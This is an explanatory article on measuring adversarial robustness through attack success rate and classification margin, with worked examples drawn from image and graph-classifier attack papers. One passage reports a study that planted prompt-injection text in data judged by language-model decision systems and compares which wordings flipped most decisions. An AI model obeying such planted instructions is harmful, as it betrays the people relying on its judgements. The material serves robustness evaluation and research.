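# Attack success rate and classification margin as measures of adversarial robustness

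## Classifiers, attacks and what it means to be robust

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when its input changes slightly, even when someone chose the change to cause a mistake. Researchers have studied it mostly in classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as photographs by the object in them, emails into spam and legitimate mail, or scientific papers by topic. According to the taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, researchers had shown by 2004 that small changes could fool the simple classifiers in spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, later attacked graph neural networks, which classify the members of a network (accounts, proteins,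 papers) partly by their connections.

Robustness matters for security because spammers and fraudsters have a reason to fool the models that look for them. It also matters because data contains ordinary errors. The gene interaction networks that biologists build often contain spurious links, and a model that can be misled by a few wrong links is unreliable even if nobody put them there on purpose.

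Researchers usually measure a classifier's robustness by attacking it. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of correct predictions that the attack turned wrong, or the drop in classification margin, which is how much the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class shrank. Interpreting either number requires understanding what a classifier computes, which changes it should withstand, and what an attack does.

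### From scores to a label

A neural network classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and computes one score for each class. These scores, called logits, can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Logits of 2, 1 and −1 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" become probabilities of 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 percent. The classifier's label is the class with the largest probability, here "cat". Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so this is also the class with the largest logit.

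The scores usually vary smoothly with the input, but the label changes only when a different class gets the highest score.

A graph classifier like the one Zügner and his co-authors attacked produces a separate list of class scores for every node. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations and the classes are topics. The standard model, a graph convolutional network, combines each node's attributes with those of its neighbours and applies learned weights. It does this twice, so a paper's scores depend on everything within two steps of it. Someone can therefore change a paper's classification by editing its neighbourhood, without touching the paper itself.

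### The perturbation set and its radius

Changing enough pixels can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and a sensible classifier should then change its label. Any definition of robustness therefore has to specify which changes should not affect the label. The perturbation set of an input x, written Φᵣ(x), contains all the changed versions of x that the model should classify like the original. The radius r is the size of the set.

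For images, the most common choice is to limit the change to each pixel. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.01 admits every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.01. The limit applies to the largest change, not the total, so all the pixels may change at once, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a radius of 0.007, on the network's own scale, to change the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. That is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the eye cannot see it.

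On a graph, the natural unit for measuring a perturbation is the edge. For example, Cora-ML is a citation network with 2,810 papers and 7,981 links in the version that Zügner and colleagues used. The perturbation set for one of its papers could contain every graph that results from adding or removing at most five of that paper's links, which gives a radius of five. An evaluator can also forbid any change at the paper itself and permit changes only at a few of its neighbours. This models a fraudster who has hijacked some accounts but not the one being classified.

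Both constructions approximate the requirement that the change should not alter what the input means, which is harder to define. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure captures human perception perfectly. For handwritten digits, Goodfellow and his co-authors used a radius of 0.25, far larger than the one for the photograph. They justified it on the grounds that each pixel represents roughly "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. Similarity is harder to judge for graphs, because nobody can see whether two networks of thousands of nodes are alike. Zügner and his co-authors therefore added a statistical condition, counting a perturbed graph only if its distribution of links per node passed a strict test of similarity to the original.

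A statement about robustness is therefore incomplete without specifying the perturbation set. More robustness is also not always better. As Günnemann observes in a 2022 survey chapter on robustness in *Graph Neural Networks*, a good classifier should change its label at a large enough radius.

### A claim about every member of the set

Suppose a model f gives an input x its correct label y. The model is robust at x, for radius r, if f(x′) = y for every x′ in Φᵣ(x). The weight of the definition rests on the word "every". Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation*, write it with the logician's "for all" sign and treat an adversarial example, a member of the set on which the correct prediction becomes wrong, as a counterexample in the ordinary mathematical sense. (Their version compares the new label with the model's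 original label instead of the true one. When the original prediction is correct, the two come to the same thing.)

A larger perturbation radius includes every perturbation allowed at a smaller one, so a prediction that is robust at radius five is also robust at radius three, and an adversarial example at radius three is still one at radius five. For a whole test set, Chen et al. define robustness as the proportion of predictions that are robust. A model can be robust without being accurate. A classifier that gives every input the same label never changes its prediction, so it is robust on every input it classifies correctly, however few those are. Günnemann therefore wants accuracy reported alongside robustness.

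Robustness at x is a claim about every perturbation in the allowed set, so one adversarial example refutes it, while a harmless perturbation settles only its own case. Testing perturbations one by one proves robustness only if the tests cover the entire set, and these sets are far too large for that. In the Cora-ML example, a given paper might gain or lose a link to any of 2,809 other papers, and there are about 1.45 × 10¹⁵ ways to alter exactly five of those links. A computer that classified a million altered graphs per second would need some 46 years to check this one paper. Checking every version of an image is even less feasible. A small greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each of which may go one brightness step up, one step down or stay the same, has up to 3⁷⁸⁴ versions, a number with 375 digits.

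Testing a large random sample of perturbations can give a badly misleading picture of robustness, as a simple model shows. Suppose a classifier computes a score as a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs and answers "cat" whenever the score is positive. Every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, the radius is 0.01 per input, and the score for some picture is 0.5. If a perturbation moves each input up or down by 0.01 at random, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.01. But if it moves every input in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, twice what it takes to flip the label. The classifier is therefore not robust at this picture, even though millions of random trials would find no failure. This example follows Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that the worst-case shift of a linear score grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while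 random noise has an expected effect of zero.

### Attacks as searches

An attack tries to find a harmful perturbation without checking every possible one. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) writes, "An attack is a search procedure". The attack takes an input, a perturbation set and some access to the model, and returns the most damaging perturbation it found in that set.

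For images the search usually follows the loss, a number L that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input tells, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, and how steeply. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, computes this gradient once and shifts every pixel by the full radius in the harmful direction:

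x′ = x + r · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

On handwritten digits with a radius of 0.25, this single step raised the error rate to 99.9 percent for a simple one-layer classifier and 89.4 percent for a deeper network. For logistic regression, where the score is a weighted sum as in the example above, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so one long step in the initial direction may end at a point that is not especially harmful. Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM was designed for speed, not to find the best perturbation.

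Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size and Π is projection, which returns any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. For a per-pixel limit, this means clipping each pixel to its permitted range. The search often begins at a random point in the set, and an evaluator can repeat it from several such points and keep the worst result for the classifier. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD a standard tool in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They describe FGSM and PGD as different attempts to maximise the loss over the perturbation set, and they acknowledge that nobody can be certain a given attack has found the most harmful point.

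Attacks on graphs need another kind of search, because an edge is either present or absent and cannot change by a small amount. Nettack, the attack by Zügner and his co-authors, is a greedy search. It first replaces the network with a simplified linear model that is quick to evaluate. Then it tries each permitted change to an edge or attribute, keeps the one that most favours a wrong class, and repeats until the changes reach the allowed radius. A greedy search can miss pairs of edges that do little harm separately but a lot together. The linear model may also rank the edges differently from the real model. The researchers accept these compromises because even the simplified problem is intractable to solve exactly.

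### What the attacker knows and what the attack may change

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and usually its learned weights, and can therefore compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and may only be able to submit inputs and read the resulting scores or labels. NIST calls the cases in between gray-box, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Black-box attackers can estimate gradients from repeated queries, typically fewer than a thousand with recent techniques. They can also attack a substitute model and use the same adversarial inputs on the target, which often works because different models tend to fail on the same inputs.

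The definition of robustness does not involve an attacker. Whether an adversarial example exists depends on the model and the perturbation set, while the attacker's knowledge affects how easily a search finds one. For this reason, Günnemann prefers white-box attacks for judging the worst case. A black-box attack may fail to find an adversarial example only because it lacked information.

The attacks described so far change the input to a model that has already been trained, which researchers call evasion. A poisoning attack changes the data before training and so damages what the model learns. The distinction is less clear for graphs than for images, because a graph model often trains on the same network whose remaining nodes it will classify. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, poisoned graphs, and by Günnemann's account, altering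 5 percent of the edges lowered accuracy by about 6 to 16 percentage points. The damage was in the model's weights, since a model trained on the clean graph lost hardly any accuracy on the altered one, while a model trained on the altered graph did badly even on the clean one. A poisoning result is therefore evidence about a training procedure as much as about any finished classifier, and the definition of robustness above applies directly only to evasion.

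Attack success also depends on whether the attack is local or global. A local attack may choose a different perturbation for each prediction, while a global attack must change many predictions with one shared perturbation. For example, an attack on two nodes of a graph might have a radius of one edge, where adding edge A flips only the first node's label and adding edge B flips only the second's. A local attack can add A for the first node and B for the second, so it succeeds on 100 percent of the nodes. A global attack has to choose one edge, so it succeeds on 50 percent, even though the model and the radius are the same. Both figures are correct, but local attacks are suited to testing whether a particular account could disguise itself, and global attacks to testing how far a single corrupted network could degrade the whole system. Evaluators normally perturb each image separately, so attacks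 on image classifiers are usually local, even when this isn't stated. Some authors call local attacks "targeted" and global attacks "untargeted", which can be confusing because in work on images a targeted attack is one that aims at a particular wrong label.

Opposite all these searches stands the certificate, a proof that no member of the perturbation set changes a prediction.

Günnemann's chapter ends by discussing how to evaluate robustness and lists the usual empirical measures: the fall in accuracy after an attack, the attack success rate, and the classification margin and its drop. He objects that they all depend on the attack the evaluator used. If that attack fails, the evaluator counts the prediction as robust, even though a better attack might have changed it, so the assessment tends to overestimate robustness. He concludes that these measures mostly reflect the power of the attack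 and "only weakly the robustness of the model".

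## Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of a classifier's correct predictions that an attack turns wrong. Let C be the set of test inputs x for which the classifier's label f(x) equals the true label y before the attack, and let x′ be the altered input that the attack returns. Then

attack success rate = (number of inputs in C with f(x′) ≠ y) / (number of inputs in C).

The attack success rate excludes inputs that the classifier gets wrong before the attack. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of audio attacks on models that combine sound, video and text, gives the usual reason, that the model's ordinary errors would otherwise inflate the rate. *SAIPAS* (2025), which deals with attacks on radar image recognition, notes that researchers have also called the attack success rate the fooling rate and the error rate.

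### One attack, several percentages

Suppose a test set has 1,000 inputs and the classifier gets 900 of them right. An attack flips 360 of the 900. This one experiment yields several percentages:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |
| Attack success rate | 360 / 900 | 40% |
| Drop in accuracy | 360 / 1,000 | 36 points |
| Robust accuracy | 540 / 1,000 | 54% |
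| Error after attack | 460 / 1,000 | 46% |

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, write the link between them as

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate),

which here gives 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54.

The identity holds only if the 100 inputs that were misclassified before the attack still count as wrong afterward. Malekzadeh Goradel and her co-authors ensure this by attacking only the correctly classified inputs. If an evaluator attacks every input, a few wrong predictions become right by accident. With 20 such cases, accuracy after the attack would be 56 percent, and solving the identity for the success rate would give 37.8 percent instead of 40. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) calculated the rate both directly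 and from the identity for 36 image classifiers and 19 attacks. The rate from the identity was 3.09 percentage points too low on average, though it ranked the models consistently.

A much larger discrepancy arises when papers use the name "attack success rate" for different rows of the table. For the same classifier and attack, three papers could report 40, 36 and 46 percent. The choice of row can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose a second classifier gets only 600 of the 1,000 inputs right, and the attack flips 180 of those 600. The attack's success rate is then 30 percent, so the second classifier's correct predictions seem more robust than the first's. But its error after the attack is 58 percent, compared with 46 percent for the first. Both comparisons are valid, though anyone deciding which classifier to deploy probably cares more about error after the attack. Readers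 can calculate either measure from the other if the paper also reports clean accuracy.

Counting images that a network would misclassify anyway can inflate the attack success rate. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, took networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and applied them to four sets of medical images without further training. They counted every image misclassified after the perturbation as a success, including those the network would have got wrong without it. For convolutional networks under white-box attack, the rate stayed between 93.1 and 94.1 percent while the perturbation radius grew sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255. They infer that success and perturbation size capture different dimensions of adversarial behaviour. A simpler explanation is that the networks may have misclassified most of these images without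 any attack. One of the datasets has nine types of tissue, and a classifier that picked among them at random would be wrong on 89 percent of the images.

The denominator can also count perturbed versions instead of inputs. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests decision models, which read an instruction and some data and return a choice, a judgement or a score instead of free text. It defines a per-input rate, which counts an attack as successful if any perturbed version of the input fools the model, and a per-version rate, which counts each version separately. If each of 100 inputs has ten perturbed versions and one of the ten fools the model, the per-input rate is 100 percent and the per-version rate is 10 percent. The per-input rate matches the definition of robustness, since one adversarial example is enough to show that the model is not robust on that input.

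### Local attacks and the drop from a global attack

On graphs, researchers typically report a success rate for local attacks and a drop in accuracy for global ones. Günnemann observes that the local success rate is naturally higher. A small part of the difference arises because the success rate is a share of only the nodes that were classified correctly before the attack. If 900 of 1,000 nodes were classified correctly, flipping 360 of those predictions gives a 40 percent success rate but a drop in accuracy of only 36 points. The rest arises because a local attack can change the graph differently for each node.

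Let F(v, G′) be 1 if the perturbed graph G′ flips the prediction for node v, and 0 otherwise. If both searches were perfect, the two attacks would flip

local: Σᵥ max F(v, G′)  global: max Σᵥ F(v, G′),

where each maximum runs over the same perturbation set. The local total can never be smaller, because the best graph for a node is at least as damaging to that node as any graph it has to share. On a large graph the gap can be enormous. If the radius is one edge and 360 of 900 correctly classified nodes each have some edge that would flip them, the local attack flips all 360, while the single edge of a global attack affects only the nodes close to it and might flip a dozen.

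Published global attacks can usually change far more edges than local ones. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that a customary limit of 5 percent of all edges permits 263 changes on the citation network Cora, which the attack can place anywhere in the graph. Local and global results from different papers therefore tend to differ in radius as well as in kind, and the inequality above no longer applies to them.

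### Combining several attacks

A prediction is robust only if every possible attack fails on it. An evaluator who runs several attacks should therefore count a prediction as flipped if at least one of them flips it.

Suppose a second attack also flips 360 of the 900 correct predictions, including 200 that the first attack flipped. Each attack has a success rate of 40 percent, so both the average and the best single result are 40 percent. Together they flip 360 + 360 − 200 = 520 predictions, or 57.8 percent, and the same classifier's measured robust accuracy falls from 54 to 38 percent.

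The second attack adds more when the predictions it flips overlap less with those flipped by the first. It would have added nothing if it had flipped the same 360 predictions, and the combined rate would have been 80 percent if there had been no overlap. Running two attacks that search in different ways is therefore more informative than running two near-copies of PGD. AutoAttack follows this reasoning by combining complementary attacks, and it needs no tuning. According to Zimmerli and colleagues, it is the default test in RobustBench, a public ranking of models by robustness.

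Lan and colleagues tested prompt injection, which means planting text that tells a model what to answer. They tried four wordings, each appended to the data the model had to judge. On a model called OpenJEV, the most effective wording flipped 51.1 percent of the initially correct decisions, and 67.2 percent were flipped by at least one of the four. The most effective wording also differed between models. Repeating the desired answer several times was the least effective of the four on OpenJEV but the most effective on three other models, KEV, Bosun and Liquid D1. A comparison of models based on a single wording would therefore depend heavily on which wording the evaluator chose.

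### The radius

A larger radius allows more perturbations, so success rates measured at different radii are not comparable. Comparing two models at a single radius can also be misleading. Plotting success rate over many radii avoids both problems.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew such curves for image classifiers with an attack that stops as soon as the label flips, which gives the smallest change the attack found for each image. The success rate at radius r is then the share of images whose smallest change is no larger than r. To summarise a curve in one number, they report the distortion at which 90 percent of the images have flipped, measured as the mean squared change per pixel value. On 64 by 64 pixel photographs of 30 kinds of food, this distortion was 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ for an ordinary ResNet-50 network, equivalent to changing each value by about 0.4 percent of the brightness range.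 After adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, it was 3.16 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1.8 percent. The training had therefore raised the distortion needed by a factor of 23. An evaluator who tested only at the larger distortion might conclude that it had achieved little, because the success rate would be at least 90 percent for both networks.

A robust accuracy curve starts at the model's clean accuracy at radius zero, whereas a success rate curve starts at zero. Two models' accuracy curves can therefore cross. Malekzadeh Goradel and her co-authors found that classifiers of high-resolution images tended to be more accurate on clean data and could stay more accurate under very small perturbations, but classifiers of low-resolution images needed much larger perturbations before they failed on most inputs. Which of them is more robust depends on the radius. Günnemann recommends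 extending the curve to large radii to show a model's limits.

Holding the radius fixed is not enough to fix the number, since it also rises with search effort.

### Any wrong label, or a particular one

In image classification, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the wrong label chosen in advance. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so a perfect untargeted search would succeed at least as often as a targeted one. Robustness is defined as excluding any wrong label, so the untargeted success rate is the natural one for judging it.

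To reach 90 percent success, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues needed 2.2 to 3.9 times as much squared distortion for targeted attacks as for untargeted ones, averaged over target classes, and 3.0 to 6.5 times as much for the hardest target class. They also used a different denominator for the targeted rate, counting every image that neither belongs to the target class nor is already assigned to it by the classifier. This includes some images that the classifier gets wrong before the attack.

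Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that FGSM, the one-step attack, reached a randomly chosen target class less than 3 percent of the time at every setting. Its success rate also fell as the radius grew. The true rate cannot fall as the radius grows, because the larger perturbation set contains the smaller one. The measured rate fell because a single long step was a poor way to find a particular class. When the researchers divided the perturbation into ten shorter steps, the attack did very well on all 18 models.

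### What counts as a success

The same 2018 study contains an example of how the definition of success can make a fragile model look strong. Su and colleagues used an attack by Carlini and Wagner with an adjustable confidence level, κ. At κ = 0, the target class only has to have the highest logit. At κ = 40, its logit has to exceed every other logit by 40, so after softmax the runner-up's probability is less than 10⁻¹⁷ times the winner's.

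With κ = 0, the attack succeeded almost every time on almost all the models. With κ = 40, its success rate dropped to nearly zero on MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network designed for phones. Yet this network was one of the most vulnerable in the study when measured by the size of the perturbation needed to change its label. Su and colleagues explain that the range of the logits differs between networks, so a gap of 40 is much harder to reach in some than in others. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten would not change any label or adversarial example, but it would turn a gap of 4 into a gap of 40. They conclude that success rates at high κ cannot be used to measure robustness.

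Requiring an attack to cause a high-confidence error is useful because it tends to produce adversarial examples that other models also misclassify. But an attack's failure to reach the required confidence is not evidence that the prediction is robust. The definition of success matters even more when a language model answers in free text and a judge, often another model, decides whether the attack worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that differences in the judge's error rates can distort comparisons between systems.

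### When the right label has changed

Attack success rate is overstated when it counts cases where the perturbation changed the correct label. If an attack replaces all of a paper's citations to physics with citations to biology, a classifier that switches from "physics" to "biology" may be correct, but the usual formula would count the switch as a successful attack.

Gosch and colleagues therefore add a condition. They introduce a reference classifier g that stands for the right answer, and a perturbed graph counts as adversarial only if

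1. the tested classifier agrees with g on the original graph,
2. g gives the node the same label on the perturbed graph, and
3. the tested classifier changes its label.

Nobody has such a g for real networks. Gosch and his co-authors avoided this problem by generating artificial graphs from a known statistical model, in which nodes of the same class are more likely to link to each other. They could then calculate the most probable class of any node in any graph, which is the best answer any classifier could give. Their graphs had 1,000 nodes in two classes, with about four links per node.

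The researchers attached new nodes to these graphs, linked each one to members of the opposite class, and checked whether its most probable class changed. In one setting, a node's own attributes were enough to classify 68.4 percent of nodes correctly, and attributes and links together were enough for 91.7 percent. One added link changed the right label for 9.1 percent of the nodes, two links for 25.7 percent, and four for 66.6 percent. When the attack could add two more links than the node originally had, the figure was 99.4 percent. Researchers often use perturbation sets of this size. At that size, the usual formula would assign a success rate of about 99 percent to the best possible classifier, because it correctly changes its answer nearly every time. The problem mostly disappears when attributes alone are enough to determine the class. In the setting where they did so most clearly, perturbation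 sets of the same size changed the right label for only 9.1 percent of the nodes.

Changed labels also distort the count of failed attacks. A classifier that keeps its old label after the correct one has changed is making an error, but is usually counted as robust. Gosch et al. call this over-robustness. For a graph convolutional network in one of their settings, over-robustness made up 30.3 percent of the measured robustness under a deliberately weak attack and 11.4 percent under Nettack. Correcting for it did not change the ranking of the models when the attack was strong, but could change it considerably when the attack was weak.

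All these percentages come from artificial graphs. Some indirect evidence suggests that real graphs behave similarly, since most of their nodes also have few links. On the citation network Cora-ML, papers with a single link typically kept their predicted topic through more than ten changes to their links. Gosch and his co-authors suspect over-robustness there but could not measure it directly.

For text and images, an evaluator can ask people whether an altered input still has its original label. Lan and colleagues gave their altered texts to two other language models and counted a success only if both still found the original answer. This check reduced the combined success rate from 69.7 to 36.6 percent on Jev, the model they had used to build the perturbations, and from 49.1 to 20.0 percent on KEV. It also changed the ranking of the six models. Attacks on Bosun had the lowest success rate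 before the check and the second highest after it. The check is probably too strict, since it discards any perturbation that confuses one of the two checking models, even if a person would have read it correctly. The true rates may therefore lie between the raw and the checked figures.

Human judgments are more reliable when the task is easy for people. Zimmerli and his co-authors tested attacks that cover photographs with coloured geometric masks, and asked six people to classify the masked pictures. The participants were right more than 93 percent of the time even with the heaviest masks, which supports counting the classifiers' errors on such pictures as real failures.

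### What a success establishes

A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust at that input, provided the perturbation lies within the permitted radius and does not change the correct label. This holds however the attack found the perturbation, and even if a different attack would have missed it. Anyone can confirm the result by running the classifier once on the altered input.

In the worked example, the valid success rate of 40 percent therefore means that at least 360 of the 900 correct predictions are not robust. The robust accuracy of 54 percent is an upper limit on the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly throughout the perturbation set. Better attacks can only raise the success rate and lower the robust accuracy. Both limits also hold at any larger radius for which the correct labels stay the same. Applying them to inputs outside the test set requires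 allowing for sampling error, which is about 3 percentage points either way for 900 randomly drawn predictions.

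## Classification margin and its drop under attack

The attack success rate records whether each prediction flipped. The classification margin also records how close it came. It is the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes, so it is positive for a correct prediction, negative for a wrong one and zero at a tie. The drop is the margin before the attack minus the margin after it:

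drop = m(x) − m(x′).

### Logits, probabilities and distance

The scores can be logits or probabilities. Write zₜ and pₜ for the logit and the probability of the true class. Then

logit margin = zₜ − max zⱼ  probability margin = pₜ − max pⱼ,

where each maximum runs over the wrong classes j. In the earlier cat example, with logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "fox", the logit margin is 1 and the probability margin is 0.705 − 0.259 = 0.446. The two always have the same sign, because softmax keeps the classes in order. But a logit margin can be any number, whereas a probability margin lies between −1 and 1.

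With two classes, the probability margin equals tanh(m/2), where m is the logit margin. This curve is nearly straight around zero and flattens towards −1 and 1. With more classes, the probability margin also depends on the remaining logits. If the logit for "fox" rose from −1 to 1, the logit margin would still be 1, but the probability margin would fall to 0.364.

Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, use "margin" for a third quantity, the distance from an input to the decision boundary, which is the set of points where the label changes. The distance is given a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. This distance margin has the units of the input, such as pixel brightness or number of edges. It measures robustness directly, since a correct prediction is robust at every radius smaller than its distance margin. The share of inputs whose distance margin exceeds r is therefore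 the true robust accuracy at radius r.

Nobody knows how to compute the distance margin efficiently for deep networks in general. An attack that looks for the smallest harmful perturbation gives only an upper limit on the margin, because it may miss a closer adversarial example. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) therefore treats robustness curves from such attacks as estimates. Computing the logit margin takes a single run of the classifier. Readers have to check which margin a paper means, because *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses "margin" by itself only for the distance, while Günnemann uses "classification margin" for the difference in probabilities.

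### The Nettack plot

Zügner and colleagues showed the effect of Nettack by plotting the probability margins of individual nodes. For each of five random splits of the data, they chose 40 correctly classified nodes: the 10 with the largest margins, the 10 with the smallest and 20 at random. The attack could make as many changes as the node had links, plus two. The plot has one column of dots for the clean graph and one for each attack. Each dot is a node, its height is the node's margin, and a dot below zero is a misclassified node.

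On Cora-ML, the researchers retrained a graph convolutional network on each altered graph. The network classified 90 percent of the targets correctly on the clean graph, and 1 percent after Nettack had edited the targets' own links and attributes. When Nettack could edit only five of a target's neighbours, the network classified 67 percent correctly. A baseline that linked targets at random to nodes of other classes left 61 percent correct.

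Counting the dots on each side of zero is enough to calculate the attack success rate:

attack success rate = (number of inputs with m(x) > 0 and m(x′) < 0) / (number of inputs with m(x) > 0).

The formula uses only the signs of the margins. It counts an attack as failed whether the node's margin drops from 0.9 to 0.01 or stays at 0.9, while the plot shows the difference between these cases.

The average drop in margin does not show what fraction of predictions an attack flipped, which the success rate measures. Suppose ten predictions start with a margin of 0.5. One attack lowers all ten to 0.05, and another lowers five of them to −0.4 and leaves the other five unchanged. The average drop is 0.45 in both cases, but the first attack has a success rate of 0 percent and the second 50 percent. Part of the second attack's drop comes from lowering margins further below zero after the predictions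 had already flipped.

The choice of targets also affects the average drop. Half the nodes in the Nettack plot were chosen for their extreme margins, so their average drop does not estimate the drop for the whole network. The most confident predictions can also contribute the largest drops, because a probability margin cannot go below −1. A node that starts at 0.95 can fall by up to 1.95, while one that starts at 0.05 can fall by only 1.05. *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification* (2020) selected its targets in the same way and scored attacks by the decrease in margin, so both cautions apply to its results.

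The importance of a small margin depends on how far the class scores can still move. *FragileFlow* (2026) proves that if no class score changes by more than ε, the margin falls by at most 2ε, because the true class can lose ε while a rival gains ε. A prediction that survives an attack with a logit margin of 0.2 therefore stays correct under any further change that moves each logit by less than 0.1. The bound does not limit how far a permitted perturbation can move the logits.

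### Why raw drops cannot rank models

Scaling up all of a classifier's logits changes its margins but not the labels it predicts. Suppose a two-class model gives an input the logits (2, 1), and an attack changes them to (1.2, 1.0). The table compares this model with a copy whose logits are ten times as large.

| Model and margin | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, logits | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
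| Scaled copy, logits | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Original, probabilities | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Scaled copy, probabilities | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The copy and the original are equally robust because they give every input the same label. Yet measuring the drop in logits makes the copy appear ten times as fragile as the original, while measuring the drop in probabilities makes it appear more robust.

Margins measured in probabilities still depend on the scale of the logits, even though probabilities always run from 0 to 1. Large logits push the margins before and after the attack towards 1, where even a big change in logits barely changes the probabilities. Very small logits push both margins towards 0. In this example, a scaling factor of about 3 gives the largest probability drop, 0.61, and other factors can give any smaller positive drop.

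Real networks also differ in the scale of their logit margins. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) studied adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. For each network, they found the logit margin below which 95 percent of non-robust images fell, at a radius of 8/255 per pixel. It was 1.20 for one network and 11.04 for another with the same ResNet-18 architecture. An image with a logit margin of 5 would probably be robust in the first network, but in the second its margin would be well within the range where most non-robust images fall. The second network was also less robust, with a robust accuracy of 37 percent, compared with 51 percent for the first.

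Researchers still sometimes read raw margins as a sign of robustness. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) states that larger logit margins suggest more robust predictions, and its training method penalises any margin below 1. Scaling up a network's logits could remove that penalty on every image it already classifies correctly, without moving its decision boundary.

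### What normalisation can repair

The simplest remedy is to divide the drop by the initial margin. In the example, both models then lose 80 percent of their logit margin. This relative drop exceeds 100 percent exactly when the label flips. It is erratic for inputs that start close to the boundary, where a fall from 0.01 to −0.19 is a drop of 2,000 percent.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, divides the logit margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat example this gives (2 − 1) / (2 − (−1)) = 1/3. The ratio stays the same if every logit is multiplied by the same positive number or has the same constant added to it. It requires at least three classes, and Croce and Hein designed it as an objective for attacks to optimize rather than a measure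 to report.

Both remedies remove a scaling factor that applies to the whole model, but they do not show how quickly the margin shrinks as the radius grows. If two models have each lost 80 percent of their margin, one model's prediction might flip at a slightly larger radius, while the other's scores might level off.

The Lipschitz constant L of the margin is the most that the margin can change per unit of change in the input. If the margin is m, no perturbation smaller than m/L can flip the label. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses this result to connect margins with provable robustness. The ratio m/L is in the units of the input, and multiplying the logits by 10 doesn't change it because m and L both grow by the same factor.

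For the linear classifier with 10,000 inputs described earlier, the score was 0.5 and each weight was 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every input by one unit can change the score by at most 100, so m/L = 0.5/100 = 0.005. Here the ratio is exactly the distance to the boundary, so a perturbation with radius 0.01 was more than enough to cross it. For a deep network, the ratio may be far below the true distance, and computing L exactly is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Wu and Yu estimated L as the steepest slope among 51,200 random points around the input. If the slope is steeper somewhere between those points, the estimate is too low and the resulting distance may be too high, so it no longer guarantees that smaller perturbations leave the classification unchanged.

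### Averages and minorities

Even when margins have a common unit, their average over the test set can hide the fact that some images are vulnerable. Suppose model A has a distance margin of 0.04 on each of 100 images, while model B has 0.10 on 80 of them and 0.01 on the other 20. Model B's average is 0.082, about twice model A's, but at a radius of 0.03, model A is robust on all the images and model B on only 80. The minimum margin, by contrast, depends only on the image closest to the boundary, so model B's minimum would be 0.01 even if only one image were that close.

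Wu and Yu nevertheless consider the average a better indicator of robustness than the minimum, and argue that ordinary training raises the minimum but lowers the average. When they trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the smallest distance margin kept growing during training while the average fell. A theorem predicts the growth of the minimum. If a flat boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on a standard loss almost always converges to the boundary farthest from the nearest training example. In this case, moving the boundary away from a few difficult digits brought it closer to most of the others.

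The researchers then trained networks to increase the average directly. They capped each input's contribution because outliers can dominate a plain average and make it misleading.

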